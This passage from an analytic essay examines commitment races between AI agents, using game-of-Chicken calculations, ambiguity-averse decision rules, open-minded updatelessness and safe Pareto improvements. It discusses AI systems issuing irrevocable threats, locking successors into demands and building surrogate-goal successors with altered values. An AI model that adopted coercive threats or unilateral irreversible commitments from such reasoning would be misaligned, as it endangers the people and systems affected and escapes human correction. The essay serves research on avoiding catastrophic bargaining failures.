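Committing is better only if p is below 1/12, or about 8.3%. In one equilibrium, each driver independently commits with probability 1/12. They crash in one game out of 144 on average, and each averages 2.83, less than the 3 each would get if both always waited.

Being first in this race depends more on what an agent knows when it chooses than on when it chooses. Kokotajlo argues that an agent gives way to whatever commitments it knows about at that point, so it can weaken its own position by learning about its opponent too soon. In a game of chicken, a driver who predicts that the other will throw out the steering wheel is as badly placed as one who sees it happen.

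Commitments meant only for defense can lead to disaster too. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they disagree about what counts as bullying. Suppose they later bargain over 100 units of computing power, of which the second can use at most 50. Nash's bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each system 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets 66.7 and the second 33.3. If each has committed to fight for its share under the solution it prefers, the first will insist on 66.7 and the second on 50, and they will fight because the demands total more than 100.

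A delay in verification can produce the same result without a disagreement about fairness. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying what the other has done takes time, both may lock in the demand before either finds out that the other has too.

### When the crash is worse than expected

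Suppose p is 0.05. If an agent believes a crash has a payoff of −10, it values committing at 4 − 0.7 = 3.3 and waiting at 3 − 0.1 = 2.9, so it commits. If the payoff of a crash is actually −1,000, committing is worth 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −46.2. Waiting is still worth 2.9, because an agent that waits never crashes.

The agent calculated correctly, but from a misspecified model. A smaller error could also reverse the decision. At p = 0.05, committing is better only if the loss from a crash is less than 18, so underestimating that loss by half is enough.

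The example supports Clifton's point that an agent has reason to hesitate before committing if it suspects its model is wrong. Once it has made an irrevocable commitment, it can't act on what it learns later.

Ordinary expected utility can justify this hesitation if the agent can assign a probability to its suspicion. Let r be its credence that it loses 1,000 in a crash instead of 10. Committing is then worth 3.3 − 49.5r, which is less than 2.9 whenever r is above about 0.8%. The agent doesn't have to know what its mistake might be. If it has found errors this serious in one of every 50 past plans, that 2% rate is reason enough to wait.

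But the agent can't always investigate safely. Suppose r is 0.5%, so that committing immediately is worth 3.05. If the agent first finds out how much it would lose in a crash, it will commit if the loss is 10 and wait if it is 1,000, for an average of 3.30. But if the opponent commits in the meantime, the agent has to yield and gets 1. Investigating is worthwhile only if the chance of this is below about 11%. The opponent faces the same calculation, so each has a reason to stop investigating early in case the other does, even though both would be better off if both investigated.

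### Choosing by the worst model

Clifton suggested starting with two existing ways of making decisions under a doubtful model. One is the maxmin rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. The agent keeps a set of probability distributions instead of one, calculates each act's expected utility under all of them, and chooses the act whose lowest value is highest:

choose a to maximize min over P in C of EU_P(a)

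where C is the set of distributions.

This rule captures a common attitude called ambiguity aversion. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, and the share of red could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A bet that pays $1 on red is worth 30 cents at worst, and so is the same bet on black. A maxmin agent would therefore rather bet on a fair coin, which is worth 50 cents, as many people would.

In the Chicken example, suppose the set contains one model where the payoff from a crash is −10 and another where it is −1,000. The lowest value is −46.2 for committing and 2.9 for waiting, so the agent waits.

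This is the right choice here, but only because waiting is safe in both models. Suppose the agent adds a third model, in which a driver who yields to a committed opponent loses 2,000. Waiting is now worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 2,000 = −97.15 at worst. If a driver who crashes loses only 10 in the new model, the worst case for committing is still −46.2, so the agent commits. The maxmin rule also treats a one-in-a-million model the same as a probable one, unless the agent's designer leaves the unlikely model out.

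The other approach is robust control, which engineers developed and Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted for economics. The agent has one reference model, P, and imagines an adversary who can replace it with a worse one, Q, at a price. An act's value is

min over Q of [ EU_Q(a) + θ × D(Q‖P) ]

where D, the relative entropy, measures how far Q is from P. A smaller θ makes distortion cheaper for the adversary and the agent more cautious.

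In the example with a reference crash cost of 10, when θ is 10, the adversary raises the chance that the other driver commits from 5% to nearly 18%. Committing is then worth 2.58 and waiting 2.89, so the agent waits. When θ is 100, the chance rises only to 5.7%. Committing is worth 3.25 and waiting 2.90, so the agent commits and exposes itself to the full loss.

The adversary can change only the probabilities of outcomes that the reference model already includes. If that model gave even a one-in-10,000 chance that a crash would cost 1,000, then with θ at 100 the value of committing would drop to about −7.5 and the agent would wait. If the model gives such a crash no chance, no value of θ will make the agent consider it. Maxmin has the same limitation, since it guards against a bad model only if that model is in the set. Both rules therefore protect an agent only against possibilities it has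 thought of but can't weigh properly.

### Commitments that stay open to revision

Philosophers and economists call this last condition unawareness. A board-game player who has never heard of a certain rule has no credence in it at all, which is different from being uncertain about it. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an agent should do if it commits and then becomes aware of something that would have changed its mind.

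Their answer builds on updatelessness. An updateless agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility according to its initial credences, then follows it whatever it observes. The earlier agent that did well by taking 5 when a digit of π turned out to be odd followed such a policy.

Suppose Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first but foresees exactly how she will respond. If she updates in the usual way, she will yield once she sees the predictor hold firm, because yielding gets her 1 and holding firm too would get her −10. The predictor foresees this and holds firm, so Alice gets 1. If she is updateless, she adopts the policy of always holding firm, which commits her before the predictor moves without her having to give anything up. The predictor foresees this and yields, so she gets 4. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and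 thinks agents will have strong incentives to do it as early as they can.

Suppose there is a probability c that the predictor is "crazy" and will hold firm regardless. Always holding firm is then worth 4 − 14c to Alice, and being willing to yield is worth 1, since either type of predictor will hold firm if she is. She should hold firm if c is below 3/14, or about 21%. If a crash is worth −1,000, the threshold drops to 0.3%. With the payoffs that Macé and colleagues use, it is 10%.

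What if Alice has never thought of crazy predictors? She adopts the policy of holding firm, expecting the predictor to yield, and then watches it hold firm. Her model gave this no chance of happening, so she can't conditionalize on it, but it makes her realize that crazy predictors might exist. Macé and colleagues distinguish two ways to continue:

- A closed-minded Alice keeps to her plan and crashes.
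- An open-minded Alice works out what credence she should have given crazy predictors at the start. She then follows the policy that would have been best according to that credence.

Alice can be open-minded and still hold firm. If she decides that c should have been 10%, holding firm was worth 2.6 at the start, so she still holds firm and risks the crash. If she decides it should have been 50%, holding firm was worth −3, so she yields.

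But an ordinary predictor can take advantage of this. It foresees that holding firm will make Alice think of crazy predictors and then yield, so it holds firm, and she gets 1 instead of 4. Alice could prevent this by ignoring new possibilities whenever considering them would let someone exploit her, but then she would also crash into the crazy predictors. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can both always avoid exploitation and always be best by the agent's revised credences. They prefer that the policy be best by the revised credences.

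A commenter in the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any mechanism for revoking a commitment gives up value. Its authors replied that an open-minded agent gives up no expected value in the relevant sense. This seems right by Alice's revised credences. She did give up expected value by her original credences, but those left out the opponent who would have crashed into her.

The same method helps when Alice is wrong about how bad a crash would be. If she commits because she thinks a crash has a payoff of −10, and finds out in time that it is −1,000, she drops the commitment and yields to an opponent who has also committed. At p = 0.05, her policy is worth 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.85 instead of −46.2. But this assumes that p stays at 0.05. An opponent who knows how Alice revises her plans would hold firm and tell her the true payoff, or invent a worse one. Before committing,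 she would also need to make sure she could reverse the commitment, which she couldn't do if she threw away her steering wheel.

An updateless agent that cannot revise its credences can make the same mistake indefinitely. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) starts from a case with repeated demands that all depend on a single coin toss. The coin lands tails, and a predictor then asks the agent for $100 every day, explaining that after heads it would have paid $10,000 a day to anyone who pays after tails. The agent still judges policies by its original credences, under which the coin was fair and paying was an excellent policy, so it pays every day for the rest of its life.

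### Credences in what one had not thought of

Open-mindedness depends on the agent choosing sensible new credences. One popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, preserves the ratios between old ones. Suppose an agent gives a 5% chance to the opponent committing and 95% to it waiting, then realizes that the opponent might hand the decision to an arbitrator. If the agent gives this a 20% chance, the rule reduces the others to 4% and 76%. Macé and colleagues cite critics who object that a new possibility can also be evidence about the old ones. If the agent instead discovers an easy way to make binding commitments, it should raise its credence that the opponent will commit relative to its credence that the opponent will wait.

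Open-minded Bayesianism develops Clifton's favored approach of adding hypotheses as one goes along. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that the original version loses the usual guarantee that an agent's predictions will converge to those of the true hypothesis, and proposes a version that restores a form of it. But a long-run guarantee is of little help to an agent that can make an irreversible commitment only once.

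In *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025), DiGiovanni argues that unawareness can leave an agent with credences too vague to rank its options. Suppose Alice can say only that her chance of having missed a 1,000-point crash is between 0.1% and 5%. Committing is worth between 0.83 and 3.25, and waiting is worth 2.9. If she requires every credence in the range to agree, she can't rank the two options. The maxmin rule favors waiting, but adopting that rule is a further decision about how to treat vagueness, and her credences don't support it.

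### Conditional commitments

Alice might avoid some of these problems by committing to something less stubborn. Clifton describes an agent that commits to carry out its threat only if the other side refuses a particular split. In Chicken, this could mean holding firm unless the opponent agrees that both will yield. Here is what Alice gets from each policy if a crash costs 10:

| Alice's policy | Opponent has committed to hold firm | Opponent waits | Opponent makes the same conditional commitment |
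|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold firm | −10 | 4 | −10 |
| Wait | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Hold firm unless both yield | −10 | 3 | 3 |

If 5% of opponents have already committed to hold firm and the rest wait, the conditional commitment is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 2.35, which is worse than waiting. If the payoff from a crash is −1,000, its value falls to −47.15. But the commitment deters opponents who see it before they choose. They get 3 by agreeing and −10 by committing to hold firm, whereas they would get 4 by committing if Alice waited. The conditional commitment therefore works only if Alice makes it early enough, so she is again racing to commit first, though winning now gets her a fair deal.

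Alice could make a milder threat. If an opponent insists on holding firm, she holds firm too with a probability of just over 1/14, and otherwise yields. The opponent then averages slightly less than the 3 it would get from the fair deal, so it gains nothing by refusing. Against an opponent who can't be deterred, Alice averages about 0.2 instead of −10. But to choose the right probability, she has to know how bad a crash would be. If a crash gives each of them −1,000, a probability of 1/14 leaves her with an average of about −70 against the opponent who can't be deterred, when a probability of about 1/1,000 would have been enough to deter the others.

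Both versions also rely on the two sides recognizing the same deal as fair. Clifton admits that a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal can easily fail for this reason, and suggests committing instead to a bargaining procedure, such as alternating offers.

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe another way to use commitments, modelled on disarmament. The players take turns verifiably giving up some of their options, and each continues only because the other does. The steps have to be small, because if Alice gave up the option of holding firm all at once, her opponent would have no reason to do the same. Determining whether such a process can succeed is NP-hard in general, but cooperation is always attainable if the players can also remove particular ways of randomizing.

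### Making the crash less costly

Safe Pareto improvements keep each side's demands the same but change what happens when those demands conflict. In Clifton's example, two countries dispute a territory. Suppose it is worth 100 to each, both would lose 20 by going to war, and the first country would win with a probability of 60%. Fighting is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the first and 40 − 20 = 20 to the second. If they instead let a simulator they both trust pick the winner with the same probabilities, the values rise to 60 and 40.

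In Chicken, the drivers could agree that if both hold firm, a coin toss will give one of them 4 and the other 1. This protects them even if they are wrong about how bad a crash is. Suppose both believe a crash would give each of them −10, and each holds firm 1/12 of the time, but the true payoff is −1,000. They average about −4.0 each without the agreement and 2.9 with it.

The agreement could change how the drivers bargain. When a crash is harmless, each driver does better by committing, whatever the other does. They will then always toss the coin and average 2.5 each, less than the 3 each would get if both yielded. DiGiovanni therefore considers requiring each side to make the same demands it would have made if the other had refused to take part. A surrogate goal works similarly. An agent builds a successor that cares about something harmless slightly more than about the agent's real goal,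 so that others threaten the harmless thing instead. The successor must not concede or demand more than the agent would have.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, 2024) summarizes a result by DiGiovanni and colleagues that agents who are sufficiently transparent to each other have individual incentives to avoid catastrophic bargaining failures. In their construction, no side ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything, so in Chicken each gets at least 1. The proof makes some strong assumptions: the agents commit independently of each other, they don't expect those who refuse the scheme to bargain harder against those who accept it, and they can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. DiGiovanni says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally,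 which invites exploitation.

A hasty commitment can rule out these schemes. DiGiovanni imagines developers who, for good safety reasons, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, no one could approve a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), outside participants at a February workshop stressed the need for clearer concepts and for testing models for unambiguously bad behavior. DiGiovanni's April agenda includes planned tests of whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. In his informal experience, current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements.

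### Doubts about credibility

None of this matters much if AI systems can't make convincing commitments. Carrying out a threat usually harms whoever made it, and achieves nothing once the victim has refused. A victim who reasons this way will ignore the threat. People's threats are sometimes credible anyway because people don't reason like this. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People typically refuse unfair splits, even though accepting would leave them richer.

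Clifton points out that AIs lack evolved signals such as visible anger and may become harder for others to interpret. In the Chicken example, even slight disbelief can make committing a mistake. Suppose a share s of the drivers who wait don't believe the commitment and hold firm themselves. With p = 0.05 and a crash payoff of −10, committing is worth 3.3 − 13.3s, so it beats waiting only if s is below 3%.

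Kokotajlo thinks AIs will be able to commit much more easily than humans because they can alter their own code. But the other side must still be able to check that the altered code is what runs, as with programs that read each other's source code. Clifton observes that better monitoring can reveal a doomsday device while a country is still building it, but can also give a driver in a game of chicken more reason to throw away the steering wheel, because the other driver is more likely to see it happen.

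### Doubts about racing

Others question whether sensible agents would race to commit at all. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligent AI could resist influence by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. In a game of chicken, an opponent gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel if the other driver isn't looking, but that driver also can't see when to yield to an opponent who has already thrown theirs away. The paper's author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

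In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discusses a simpler defense, becoming someone who always ignores threats. If everyone can see this, nobody has a reason to threaten you. Parfit then imagines a threatener who forgets this, makes another threat over a coconut, and blows them both up when the victim ignores it. He concludes that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore that threat. By the standard of bounded optimality, the policy is good if such opponents are rare enough. In Chicken, they must make up less than 21% of opponents if a crash means a loss of 10, and less than 0.3% if it means a loss of 1,000. An agent that doesn't know the size of the loss can't tell which limit applies.

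Kokotajlo considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are rare among people, so we should expect them to be rare among AIs. He replies that AIs may be able to make more devastating commitments, may be harder to retaliate against, and may care less about reputation. He also doubts that intelligence alone will protect AIs, since they are under pressure to commit early, before they have become wise. He says he isn't certain the problem is big.

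### The price of caution

An agent that is known to wait will meet more opponents who commit. The calculations above fixed p at 0.05, but if everyone knows that Alice always yields to a committed opponent, p could rise to 1. Waiting would then be worth 1 instead of 2.9. This holds whether the agent waits out of timidity or because it follows the maxmin rule or robust control with a small θ.

Even so, Alice loses at most 3 points per encounter compared with the best she could hope for, while she might lose 1,000 in a crash. She could be exploited in more than 300 bargains before losing as much as she would in one such crash. The case for caution is much weaker if opponents can keep raising their demands. If yielding means handing over everything she has, it could be as bad as a crash, and then she no longer has a safe option to wait for. An agent therefore needs to estimate how much its opponents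 could take from it before adopting a cautious policy, and that estimate comes from the same model it already has reason to doubt.
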